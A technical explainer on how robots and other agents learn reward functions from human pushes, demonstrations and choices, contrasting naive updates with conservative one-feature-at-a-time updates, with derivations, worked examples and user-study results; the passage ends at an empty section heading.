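# How much to trust human input when learning a reward: naive and conservative updating

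## Learning a reward from people, and the question of how much to trust them

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent estimates what people want from what they do, rather than from an objective written by a programmer. The agent may be a robot arm or a language model, and the evidence may be a push, a demonstration of the whole task, a choice between two options or a rating. The approach is appealing because most people can show or correct a behaviour far more easily than they can write a formula that scores it. But what people do is imperfect evidence of what they want, so the designer must decide how far each input should move the agent's estimate.

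Suppose a robot arm carrying a cup to a table passes too close to a woman standing beside it, and she pushes it away. The robot cannot represent distance from a person, but it does represent the distance between the cup and the table, and her push happened to lower the cup a little. The robot therefore revises its estimate of the reward as if she wanted the cup lower. For the rest of the task it carries the cup lower, which she didn't ask for, and it doesn't learn to stay farther from her.

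The example comes from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), which uses it to contrast naive and conservative learning. Naive learning updates fully on every input, as if the person intended all of it and the robot could represent all of it. Conservative learning updates less, or not at all, when the input may be unintended or when the robot has no good explanation for it.

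### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The usual framework for this kind of estimation is inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses Stuart Russell's 1998 definition, in which the task is to find the reward an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Learning a reward has an advantage over copying the behaviour, because the reward carries over to situations that nobody demonstrated. In an example from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a person corrects a robot's arm closer to one table, and a robot that learns rewards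 then moves closer to a second table as well.

Much of the robotics work treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features, as Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), did for learning from an expert. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour, such as the cup's height above the table or the length of the path. Write ξ for a trajectory, meaning the robot's whole movement from start to finish, and Φᵢ(ξ) for the total of feature i along it. Then

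R(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + θₙΦₙ(ξ)

The numbers θ are the reward weights. The designer supplies the features, and the robot learns the weights. The robot's hypothesis space is the set of all reward functions it can form by varying these weights. If the cup robot has weights only for path length and closeness to the table, no setting of them expresses the woman's wish.

Even when the right reward is in the space, behaviour rarely singles it out. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) treats this as the key difficulty: a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. (A reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal.) Their way of choosing, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts it, was to require that the expert's total reward exceed that of any alternative policy by a margin. Ramachandran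 and Amir kept all the candidates instead, gave each a probability, and revised the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(θ | input) ∝ P(input | θ) × P(θ)

Here P(θ) is the probability of a set of weights before the input arrives, and P(input | θ) is the probability that a person with those weights would produce that input. The agent multiplies the two for each candidate set of weights, then rescales the products to sum to one.

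### The noisily rational person

Trust enters through P(input | θ), which researchers call the observation model. The standard one assumes that people tend to pick what is better by their own preferences, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. If a person picks option c from a set of options, then

P(c | θ) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. This is the Boltzmann model, or the model of a noisily rational person. Ramachandran and Amir used a version of it, with a parameter for their confidence in the expert's ability to choose well, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a related probabilistic treatment. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula can cover many kinds of input, provided that the designer states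 what the person was choosing from. For a comparison, the options are the two trajectories on offer. For a demonstration they are all the trajectories the person could have shown, and for switching the robot off they are switching it off and leaving it alone.

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably a person's input follows their preferences. Suppose a person chooses between two paths, one of which is better by one unit of reward. At β = 0 she picks at random, so she chooses the better path half the time. At β = 1 she chooses it 73 percent of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99 percent. The same probabilities determine how much the robot learns from her choice. Suppose the robot starts evenly split between two hypotheses, one on which the low path is better by one unit and one on which the high path is, and she chooses the low path. The robot's belief that she prefers the low path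 stays at 50 percent if β = 0, because a random choice carries no information, but it rises to 73 percent if β = 1 and above 99 percent if β = 5. As β grows without limit, Jeon and colleagues note, each choice becomes a hard constraint that eliminates every reward under which some other option would have scored higher. A single mistaken choice can then permanently rule out the true reward.

A value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling all the weights and halving β gives the same probabilities. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) therefore restrict θ to vectors of length one before they compare values of β in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*.

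Most systems fix β in advance. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes this as standard practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that tunes language models on people's choices between pairs of outputs. With a fixed β, a system treats careful and careless answers as equally reliable.

### Four ways an input can mislead

A fixed, moderate β is a sensible allowance for random slips, such as a shaking hand or a wrong button press. These errors have no consistent direction and tend to cancel over many inputs. When Bobu and colleagues recorded a real person guiding the arm to keep the cup near the table, the right weights were still the most probable, though the belief was less sharply peaked than after a perfect, computer-generated demonstration.

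Side effects are harder to deal with. A seven-jointed arm is awkward to push in exactly one way, so someone who presses it towards the table may also tilt the cup. The robot has a feature for tilt, and the correction changes the tilt even though the person had no complaint about it. Because arms and bodies have a fixed geometry, these errors often go in the same direction. Consistent errors do not cancel out, and they look just like a preference.

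The woman with the cup pushed deliberately and executed the push well, but her motive lies outside the hypothesis space. This is a form of misspecification, the general term for a truth that lies outside the agent's assumptions. A designer can add a feature for distance from people. Bobu and colleagues encourage such additions but still expect any model to miss the motive behind some human actions. They also point out in their 2020 paper that the more expressive the hypothesis space is, the more easily some wrong hypothesis will fit a given input fairly well, and the agent then mistakes a missing motive for slight noise.

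Finally, the robot's model of how people act may be wrong, and then the inference can fail even if the hypothesis space contains exactly what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post for the AI Alignment Forum's value learning series, describe someone who walks to a cafe that has already closed. A model that assumes she has full knowledge will infer that she wanted something else, such as a walk. They also simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days of watching, a learner that assumes she is rational apart from random noise is very confident that she does not care about the task. When she finally does it, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, because the learner now attributes the whole sequence to noise. A second learner, which allows that Alice may give too much weight to the present, never becomes confident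 of the wrong answer.

Better psychology helps, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that any behavioural model will be free of error, since a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. The Boltzmann model allows for errors only in how people choose between actions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann person would need to estimate the value of those actions perfectly. Corrections can also be misread. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, a study of 876 corrections from 120 people, notes that what a person does after stepping in may be only an acceptable recovery from a bad position. A robot that takes it for the behaviour she would like best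 will infer too much from it.

### Why uncertainty does not help when every hypothesis is wrong

Spreading belief over many hypotheses, without committing to one, protects a robot well against human slips but not against a motive that none of the hypotheses includes. This is because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another. Rescaling makes their probabilities sum to one even when they all explain an input badly, so the input still raises the probability of the hypothesis that explains it least badly.

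As an invented example, suppose the cup robot starts with three equally probable hypotheses about the weight the woman puts on closeness to the table: +1, 0 and −1. Her true weight is 0, since she cares only about the cup's distance from the arm. Suppose also that each push away from her body raises closeness to the table by 0.2, that β = 5, and that the robot treats each push as a choice between the path it had planned and the path she pushed it onto. The probability of a push is then 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27 under the three hypotheses. The robot's belief that she wants the cup lower rises from 33 to 49 percent after one push, 86 percent after five and 98 percent after ten, which leaves 2 percent for the correct weight. The robot grows more certain of the wrong weight with each push, even though a human bystander would see that she was getting more annoyed.

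Berk proved a general result of this kind in 1966. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates it with an agent that divides its belief between A and B when the truth is C. As observations accumulate, the belief concentrates on whichever of the two is closer to C. The closer hypothesis is the one with the smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over data from the real source, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the probability that the hypothesis gives. Kleijn and van der Vaart extended the analysis to infinite-dimensional models in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), so it still applies to a very rich model if the truth lies outside it.

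The closest hypothesis in this sense is the one that best predicts behaviour, but it may still be badly wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that concludes she likes boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99 percent of the time.

How much harm this does in practice depends on the case. Grünwald and van Ommen, in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), tested standard Bayesian learning on regression problems with a correct model and with a wrong one. It did excellently with the correct model, but with the wrong one its predictions were poor and overconfident. Raising the maximum size of the candidate models from 50 variables to 100 did no damage when the model was correct, but when the model was wrong, the method needed far more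 data to recover. Grünwald and van Ommen call their wrong-model test "evilly chosen", and the method did eventually recover at very large sample sizes. But a person correcting a robot gives it only a handful of inputs, so recovery at that scale is unlikely to help. Bobu and colleagues respond by having the robot check whether a correction is relevant to anything it can represent before learning from it.

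### Two errors, and how experiments measure them

The more a robot trusts people's input, the more it learns of what they meant, but the greater the risk of unintended learning, where its estimate changes in a way they did not mean. Impedance control, the most common way for a robot to handle physical contact, is at the cautious extreme. The arm gives way to a push like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so pushing never changes the plan. The naive update, which shifts every weight in proportion to the change in its feature, is near the opposite extreme.

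Regret measures how much worse the resulting behaviour is than the best behaviour under the person's true reward:

regret = θ·Φ(best trajectory) − θ·Φ(actual trajectory)

with the true weights θ in both terms. Say that the woman puts a weight of 1 on distance from her body and 0.5 on a short path. The best trajectory scores 0.9 and 0.6 on these, for a reward of 1.2. The misled robot dips towards the table and scores 0.5 and 0.4, for a reward of 0.7, so the regret is 0.5. Losey and colleagues also compute regret for the trajectory that the robot would plan from its final weights, which separates what it learned from what it did along the way. Bobu and colleagues use the plain difference in features between the ideal and actual trajectories, without the weights, so regret figures from the two papers are not on one scale.

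All of this requires a known θ, which researchers can't observe directly in a participant. Both teams therefore showed people the desired trajectory and asked them to teach it. Their studies thus test how well people can convey an assigned preference, which may be easier than conveying one of their own.

Two further measures describe the learning process. The first counts how often a weight moved in the wrong direction. The second is the length of the path through weight space, which adds up the size of every change in θ. A weight that goes straight from 0 to 0.5 travels 0.5, while one that overshoots to 0.8 and comes back to 0.5 travels 1.1. A robot that never learns travels 0, so path length favors cautious learners, and a short path is a good sign only if regret is also low.

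Researchers also measure how much effort people put into undoing mistakes. They record the total force and the time in contact, and ask participants how far they agree with statements such as "I had to undo corrections that I gave the robot." Losey and colleagues also simulated a person who wanted the cup nearer the table but whose pushes tended to move it towards her body as well. She had to correct the robot during 5.24 timesteps on average when it updated all its weights, and during 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time. The extra corrections largely served to reverse a preference about the cup's distance from her body, which she had accidentally taught the robot at the start.

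## Learning from every interaction

Robots that work near people have long treated a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, which Hogan proposed in 1985, the arm's motors apply a torque

u = K(q_plan − q) + B(q̇_plan − q̇)

where q is the arm's actual position, q_plan is where the plan puts it at that moment, the dots mark speeds, and K and B set how stiff and how damped the arm feels. The torque closes any gap that a push opens between q and q_plan, and nothing in the formula changes q_plan. Other standard reactions, such as stopping or letting the arm go slack, also make contact safer, but afterwards the robot resumes the task in the old way.

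Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that a robot wastes information if it returns to its old plan after a person pushes it. People usually step in because the robot is doing something wrong, and a robot that returns to its old plan still has the objective that caused the mistake. If it carries a mug too high, the person has to hold it down until the task ends. The paper's robot instead applies the naive update to every push, which works well in many situations.

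### Bending the path without learning why

An earlier method goes half of the way. Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, let each push bend the stretch of planned path just ahead of the robot:

new stretch = old stretch + μδHf

Here f is the force of the push, δ is the time between updates, H is a fixed curve and μ sets how far a given force moves the path. The shape of H makes the path move with the push while changing its acceleration as smoothly as possible, as human reaching movements do. The new stretch joins the old path at the same position and speed at both ends, so the person feels no jolt. A larger μ gives the person more influence, and as μ approaches zero the method turns back into impedance control.

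Ten people tested the method on a wrist exoskeleton, steering a cursor around a circle on a screen and past two obstacles on the robot's planned path. With impedance control alone, they applied an average torque of 4.64 newton-metres and pushed 58 percent of the time. When their pushes also changed the planned path, average torque fell to 2.25 newton-metres, time spent pushing fell to 21 percent, and the movement became smoother. Time in contact with the obstacles rose from 0.7 to 1.4 percent, and the average error in following the circle rose from 0.016 to 0.027 radians. Neither rise was statistically significant, but with only ten participants, a modest loss of accuracy could easily go undetected.

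Losey and O'Malley made even this robot ignore forces below a minimum, because a collision or an accidental touch would otherwise bend its path too. The more serious limitation is that the robot does not infer why the person pushed it. It is back on its original path some time after the person lets go (1.25 seconds in the experiment), and it will make the same mistake at the next obstacle.

### The exact problem and its shortcuts

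Bajcsy and colleagues start by modeling the robot's task of learning what a push was for as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard framework for decisions that depend on something hidden. Here, the hidden quantity is θ, the person's reward weights. The robot receives the reward that θ assigns to its movement, minus a penalty for the person's effort in pushing. It treats the pushes as evidence about θ, using the noisily rational model, which here scores each push by the reward that follows if the robot then acts optimally.

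An exact solution would tell the robot how to act in every situation, including when to move just to find out what she wants, but nobody can compute one while the arm is moving. Losey and colleagues point out that solvers could not finish within a second even on a toy problem with four state variables. An arm with seven joints has fourteen, plus one for each unknown weight. The method therefore makes five simplifications.

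| In the exact problem, the robot would | Instead it | What this drops |
|---|---|---|
| act partly in order to learn θ | assumes that it will know θ at the next timestep | exploratory movements, and planning around future pushes |
| keep a probability for every θ | keeps only the most probable θ | any record of how unsure it is |
| work out the best action for every state | plans one path and follows it with impedance control | a prepared response for when it is off the path |
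| score each push by the reward that follows | reads each push as a path that the person would prefer | preferences about timing, among other things |
| compare her path with all the alternatives | compares it only with its own plan | the other corrections she could have made |

The final row makes the mathematics simple. Write ΔΦ for the feature difference, the feature totals of the person's preferred path minus those of the robot's plan. With only two paths to compare, the logarithm of the probability of a correction becomes θ·ΔΦ plus a term that does not depend on θ. The robot also starts with a prior belief, a bell curve around its initial weights θ̂⁰ with variance α. After corrections 0 to t, the most probable θ is the one that maximises

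θ·(ΔΦ⁰ + … + ΔΦᵗ) − ‖θ − θ̂⁰‖² / 2α

Setting the derivative to zero gives the naive update:

θ̂ᵗ⁺¹ = θ̂⁰ + α(ΔΦ⁰ + … + ΔΦᵗ) = θ̂ᵗ + αΔΦᵗ

If the person's path has more of a feature than the robot's plan, the weight on that feature goes up, and if it has less, the weight goes down.

The derivation shows how much trust in human input is built into the update rule. The learning rate α is the variance of the prior, so choosing a large α means placing little confidence in the robot's starting weights. The rationality coefficient β does not appear in the rule because the model fixes it at 1. Any other value would multiply α.

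The sum also counts every correction equally, whether or not the robot could have predicted it. In a full two-option choice model, the step would be αβ(1 − p)ΔΦ, where p is the probability that the current weights give to the person's choice, so a push that the robot already expected would hardly change the weights. The naive rule lacks the factor (1 − p). It also does not account for whether several pushes belong together, which later work on sequences of corrections addresses.

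### One correction in numbers

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup and has two weights to learn, one for closeness to the table and one for keeping the cup upright. Path length has a fixed weight, which sets the scale. The robot starts with weights of 0 and 0.5. The person agrees about keeping the cup upright but would put 0.4 on closeness, and α is 0.5. (The numbers are invented.)

She pushes the arm straight down, and the robot measures the force. It then works out the path she seems to prefer:

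ξ_person = ξ_robot + μA⁻¹U

U is a list of forces that contains her push at the current moment and zeros everywhere else. The matrix A ties each point of the path to its neighbours, so a push on one point also bends the nearby path. Without A, the push would move only that point.

Next the robot compares features. Its own plan scored 0.2 on closeness and 0.9 on uprightness, and the bent path scores 0.6 and 0.9, so ΔΦ = (0.4, 0). The update gives

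θ̂ = (0, 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.4, 0) = (0.2, 0.5)

The robot plans a new path with these weights. The rest of the journey is lower, but still not as low as she would like, so she pushes again. If the second push has the same effect on the features, the weights become (0.4, 0.5), and she has no reason to touch the arm again.

Losey and colleagues' robot replans the whole path from start to goal, including the part it has already covered. If the new plan always began at the arm's current position, the arm would never resist a push, and the person could not feel what it was planning to do.

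### Where the rule comes from

Before anyone applied this kind of update to pushes on a moving arm, *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) used a close relative to teach outdoor robots to plan routes from an expert's examples. The method looks for weights under which the expert's path scores better than every alternative by a margin, which is larger for paths that differ more from the expert's. Each step compares the features of the expert's path with those of the strongest competing path and shifts the weights towards the expert's. Removing the margin and replacing the expert's path with the bent path gives the naive update.

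However, an expert's path is supposed to be very good, while a push is usually only an improvement. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) developed a theory of this weaker kind of feedback for systems such as search engines. If a user skips the first result and clicks on the second and fourth, she would probably have preferred a list with those two at the top, although an even better list may exist. The paper's algorithm, the preference perceptron, adds the features of the improved output to the weights and subtracts those of the output the system proposed. This is the naive update with α = 1.

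They proved that it works under mild conditions. Suppose each correction closes at least a fraction κ of the gap in reward between the system's proposal and the best option, and let s be the average amount by which corrections fall short of this. After T rounds,

average regret ≤ 2R‖θ‖ / (κ√T) + s/κ

where R is a limit on the size of the feature totals. The proof follows two quantities. The length of the estimated weight vector can grow only slowly, to at most 2R√T, because the system always proposes the option that its current weights rate highest and so never already prefers the correction. But each correction also adds its true improvement to θ̂·θ, the overlap between the estimated and true weights. That overlap cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so large improvements must eventually stop, which means that the proposals have become good.

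The first term in the bound halves when the number of rounds quadruples, and Shivaswamy and Joachims showed that no algorithm can improve on that rate in general. The second term does not shrink with time. Random errors need not add to it, since one version of the result requires corrections to be improvements only on average, but a consistent bias keeps the bound from falling to zero. The proof also assumes that the features can express what the person wants. The theory therefore supports learning from people who make clumsy corrections, but gives much less support when the corrections have side effects that always go the same way or the person has motives outside the hypothesis space.

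Real feedback can meet the basic condition. Shivaswamy and Joachims reanalysed searches by 16 students and moved the results the students had clicked to the top of the list. According to independent assessors' rankings, the new list was better than the original for about 60 percent of queries and worse for about 10 percent. Most of the remaining lists had not changed.

Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, applied the method to robots doing household chores and grocery checkout. Users either picked a better path from a ranked list or moved one point of the proposed path. For comparison, the team trained a version of maximum margin planning that treated each correction as the ideal path. On a ranking score with a maximum of 1, the coactive learner averaged 0.89 on grocery tasks and 0.85 on household tasks, while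 the comparison version averaged 0.45 and 0.54. Even a learner that uses every correction therefore does better to treat each one as an improvement than as the ideal path. Five users who trained the grocery robot themselves needed about five and a half minutes per task.

*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives the coactive update in another way, as the gradient of a general loss for corrections, with the same worst-case regret. Bajcsy and colleagues derive it from a model of how people push the robot, and they apply it during the task, whereas Jain's users had to wait for the next attempt to see any improvement.

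### What the shortcuts cost

Losey and colleagues used a simulation to compare their fast, approximate method with a fuller one. A point robot carried a cup across a plane, and the simulated person wanted the cup nearer the table. The fuller method kept a probability for each hypothesis and averaged over the hypotheses when choosing actions. When the person pushed in the way both methods assumed, normalised regret was 0.55 for the fuller method and 0.62 for the fast one. When she instead guided the robot back to her preferred path, the fuller method needed corrections at one fewer timestep than the fast one.

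Losey and colleagues call the gap between the two methods negligible compared with the gap between either method and impedance control. That is reasonable for this task, but the task was very small. The fuller method only had to choose between two values of a single weight, one of which was correct. Both methods also used the first shortcut in the table, so the comparison doesn't measure what is lost by giving up exploratory movements.

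Another simulation compared a robot that learned from corrections with one that only bent its path. The person wanted the cup kept away from a laptop. After four corrections, the learning robot followed her preferred path unaided, while the other accumulated local bends and needed more pushes and more effort. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, have the robot learn the right path directly instead of learning a reward, and report that this copes with noisy and unexpected corrections.

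### The price of ignoring people

Bajcsy and colleagues then measured how much worse off people are when a robot never learns from their corrections. Ten participants from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, corrected a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup. In the first task the robot tilted the cup, in the second it carried the cup too high, and in the third it passed over a laptop. Each participant did every task twice with the naive update and twice with impedance control alone, without learning. Each run lasted 15 seconds.

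The learning robot did better on all three objective measures (p < 0.0001 for each). People used less force (F(1,116) = 86.29) and spent less time pushing (F = 75.52). Task cost was also lower, meaning that the feature that needed correcting stayed closer to its ideal value (F = 21.85). The F statistic compares the difference between conditions with the scatter in the data, and a value near 1 would suggest no difference.

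Participants rated the robot higher with learning than with impedance control. On seven-point scales where higher is better, its average rating rose from 1.7 to 5.1 for how well it understood them, from 1.25 to 5.1 for how little effort it required, and from 1.8 to 4.8 for collaboration.

Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. They rated how easy it was to anticipate the robot's response at 4.7 for the learning robot and 4.9 for the impedance robot, and a question about surprise showed no significant difference either. One participant remarked that after a hard enough push the learning robot "would seem to fall into another mode". This is understandable, because a person can feel an arm spring back but cannot see a weight change, and so finds out what the robot has learned only when it moves.

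The study shows that total distrust does harm when the robot's objective is wrong and people push it for good reason. It provides little evidence of the harm done by total trust, because the robot began every task with a mistaken objective and never with a correct one that learning could only make worse. The robot also had just one weight to learn, so a clumsy push might move that weight too far or in the wrong direction, but could not damage a second one. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that realistic tasks involve more features, and that the robot will have to work out which of them a person is trying to correct.

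### When the push also tilts the cup

In the earlier example, the robot has weights of 0 for closeness to the table and 0.5 for uprightness, and the person wants 0.4 and 0.5. This time her hand slips, and every downward push also tilts the cup, so ΔΦ = (0.4, −0.2). When she straightens the cup, she also lifts it slightly, so ΔΦ = (−0.2, 0.3). To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume these differences stay the same after each new plan.

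| Correction | Weight on closeness | Weight on uprightness |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.50 |
| Push down | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Push down | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Straighten | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Straighten | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Push down | 0.40 | 0.50 |

After two pushes the weight on closeness is right, just as before, but the weight on keeping the cup upright, which was correct at the start, is now too low. She needs three more corrections, for a total of five instead of two. One of the three restores the closeness that she lost while straightening the cup. The path through weight space is about 1.03 long, compared with 0.4 for the clean pushes.

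All five corrections were improvements by her own standards. Ignoring path length, a downward push that tilts the cup is worth 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06 to her, and a clean one is worth 0.16. Her pushes therefore satisfy the basic condition of coactive learning, but κ is three eighths of what it would have been with clean pushes. The guarantee that regret will eventually fall still holds, but a correct weight can get worse along the way.

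Stronger side effects can make the task impossible. In this example, each unit of closeness she gains lowers uprightness by half a unit, and each unit of uprightness she regains lowers closeness by two thirds of a unit. The product of these two ratios is one third. As the product approaches 1, the number of pushes she needs grows without limit, and once it reaches 1, no combination of the two pushes can give the robot the weights she wants.

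## Learning about one feature at a time

In the last example, every downward push also tilted the cup, so the person needed five corrections to teach what two pushes would have taught without the tilt. Suppose the robot instead learns only about the feature that changed most. A downward push with ΔΦ = (0.4, −0.2) then raises the weight on closeness to the table by 0.2 and leaves the weight on uprightness unchanged. After two pushes the weights are 0.4 and 0.5, as she wants.

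The team behind the naive update proposed this rule in 2018, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI's notice *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018) reprints their abstract. They assume that a person means each correction to change a single feature, and that any other change is a side effect. The rule is conservative about how many weights change, but the robot still takes a full step on the weight it picks.

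Corrections often have side effects. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that when someone drags a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the table's edge, takes a longer path and changes its posture. Similarly, a driver who only wants to slow a semi-autonomous car may also shift it sideways. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) call this "feature coupling" in *QuickLAP*.

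### Working out which feature she meant

Losey and colleagues begin with what a perfect correction would look like. The robot's plan is the best path for its current weights, so a small change in weight i would produce a slightly different plan, with different feature totals. Write

Jᵢ = ∂Φ(ξ_robot) / ∂θ̂ᵢ

for the direction in which those totals would move. Someone who wanted to change only weight i, and who pushed perfectly, would produce a feature difference that points along Jᵢ. Real pushes only roughly do so, and the observation model allows for this:

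P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ · ΔΦ|)

The product Jᵢ · ΔΦ is large when the push lines up with the ideal direction. The absolute value accounts for the fact that the person may want either more or less of the feature. The robot picks the feature i* with the highest value of this probability, which is the one with the largest |Jᵢ · ΔΦ|.

Calculating Jᵢ means working out how the whole plan responds to each weight, which is hard to do while someone is pushing the arm. Losey and colleagues therefore assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. Jᵢ then becomes a list of zeros with a one in position i, and |Jᵢ · ΔΦ| becomes |ΔΦᵢ|. The robot simply picks the feature that changed most, treats every other change as zero, and applies the naive update to what remains:

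θ̂ᵢ* ← θ̂ᵢ* + αΔΦᵢ*

At every timestep, the robot chooses again which feature to update, so a person can still teach it several features during one task. But it always chooses one, so even an accidental knock, or a push meant to correct a feature the robot doesn't model, will change one of the weights.

### What the shortcut needs

Comparing which feature changed most makes sense only if the features have comparable scales. Suppose a push changes closeness to the table by 0.6 and the cup's orientation by 0.3, so the robot updates the weight on closeness. If the designer had scored closeness on a scale one third as wide, the same push would change it by only 0.2, and the robot would update the weight on orientation instead. Losey and colleagues therefore normalise all the features to the same sensitivity.

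With only two features, the shortcut picks correctly if both are equally sensitive. If each weight moves its own feature by 1 and the other feature by c, the full calculation for the push described above gives closeness a score of |0.6 + 0.3c| and orientation a score of |0.3 + 0.6c|. Closeness scores higher for every c between −1 and 1.

With three features, the shortcut can pick the wrong one. A robot might have weights for closeness to the table, distance from a laptop and distance from the person, with the laptop and the person on the same side. A small increase in the weight on either distance also changes the other distance, by half as much. Suppose a push changes the three features by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The shortcut picks the table, because 0.5 is the largest change. The full calculation gives the table 0.5, the laptop 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 and the person 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so it picks the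 laptop. We would expect someone protecting the laptop to move the arm away from herself too, so her distance from the arm is also evidence about the laptop, which the shortcut ignores.

### The same push under both rules

Take a robot that starts with weights of 0 for closeness to the table and 0 for cup orientation, with α = 0.5. Someone pushes the arm, and ΔΦ = (0.6, 0.3). The naive update adds 0.30 and 0.15 to the weights. The one-at-a-time rule adds 0.30 and nothing. Which result is better depends on what she meant:

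| She meant to change | Weights she wants | Naive update | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| the table only | (0.30, 0) | (0.30, 0.15) | (0.30, 0) |
| both | (0.30, 0.15) | (0.30, 0.15) | (0.30, 0) |
| the cup only | (0, 0.15) | (0.30, 0.15) | (0.30, 0) |

The last two columns are the same in every row because the robot sees only the push, not what she meant by it. If she meant only the table, the naive robot has also learned a preference about the cup, which she must now undo. If she meant both, the one-at-a-time robot hasn't learned her preference about the cup, and she needs a second push that only turns the cup, with ΔΦ = (0, 0.3), to add the missing 0.15. If she never makes that push, the cup's weight stays wrong.

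If she was trying to turn the cup and moved the arm down by accident, the accidental change is larger than the intended one. Both robots then learn a preference about the table that she doesn't have, but the naive one also learns about the cup. The one-at-a-time rule therefore helps when people's pushes are somewhat clumsy, but does worse than the naive update when the accidental change is larger than the intended one.

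### A simulated person who pulls the cup towards herself

Losey and colleagues first compared the rules on a point robot carrying coffee across a plane. The weight on path length was fixed. The robot had to learn two weights, one for the table (true value 0.5) and one for closeness to the person (true value 0). Both started at 0, so only the table weight was wrong.

One simulated person guided the robot exactly onto her preferred path whenever it strayed too far. The two rules gave identical results with her because her corrections never taught the robot anything about its distance from her. Another simulated person's pushes were noisy and also tended to pull the cup towards her body. She had to correct the one-at-a-time robot during about a third fewer timesteps than the naive robot (3.56 against 5.24, on average over 100 simulations).

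Neither simulated person ever wanted to change two features, so the simulation never tested the case where the rule discards a change the person intended. The identical results therefore don't show that caution has no downside when people push well.

### Twelve people, two tasks

The user study used a seven-jointed arm that took a cup from the participant and put it down on a table. The robot's reward function used three features: path length, distance from the table and the cup's orientation. In one task, only the weight on distance from the table was wrong, and the arm carried the cup too high. In the other, the arm also held the cup at the wrong angle, so participants had to correct the weights on both distance and orientation.

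Twelve people from the Berkeley community, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, did both tasks with both rules. None had used the robot before. The researchers showed them the robot's original path and the path they should teach. They also told them which features the robot knew about and which rule it was using, but didn't tell them to correct one thing at a time.

The table compares the one-at-a-time robot with the naive one. "Final" means the weights at the end of the task, or the path the robot would plan from them.

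| Measure | Only the table weight wrong | Both weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Final match with the true weights | no significant difference | better (p < 0.0001) |
| Final regret | not lower | lower |
| Final cup orientation | closer to ideal | closer to ideal |
| Final distance from the table | further from ideal (p < 0.001) | closer to ideal (p < 0.0001) |
| Updates in the wrong direction | fewer | fewer |
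| Path through weight space | shorter (p < 0.0001) | no significant difference |

When both weights were wrong, the one-at-a-time robot clearly learned better. Match was measured by the dot product θ·θ̂, which also rises if a robot overshoots the correct weights, but the results for regret and for both features also favored the one-at-a-time robot. When only the table weight was wrong, updating one feature at a time helped preserve the cup weight, which was correct at the start, but the robot learned the table weight less well. The improvement in cup orientation held across both tasks (F(1,81) = 11.30, p < 0.01).

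The reduction in wrong-direction updates was large for the cup weight (F(1,81) = 44.91) and the table weight (F(1,81) = 22.02), with p < 0.0001 for each. But some of this reduction is automatic, because a robot that changes one of two weights at each timestep makes half as many updates as one that changes both. It would make fewer wrong updates even if it picked the feature at random. Path length favours the cautious rule for the same reason. The share of updates that went the wrong way would be a fairer test of whether the robot picks the right feature.

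The survey gives some independent support. Participants thought the one-at-a-time robot was better at learning what they had meant to correct (F(1,33) = 5.09, p = 0.031) and left them less to undo (F(1,33) = 10.35, p < 0.01). They did not feel significantly more successful at teaching it or find its mistakes easier to reverse.

Unlike in the simulation, the rule had no significant effect on participants' effort, measured by interaction time and force. It also made no overall difference to the regret of the path the arm followed, so the benefit was mostly in what the robot had learned by the end.

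### Why the easy task went worse

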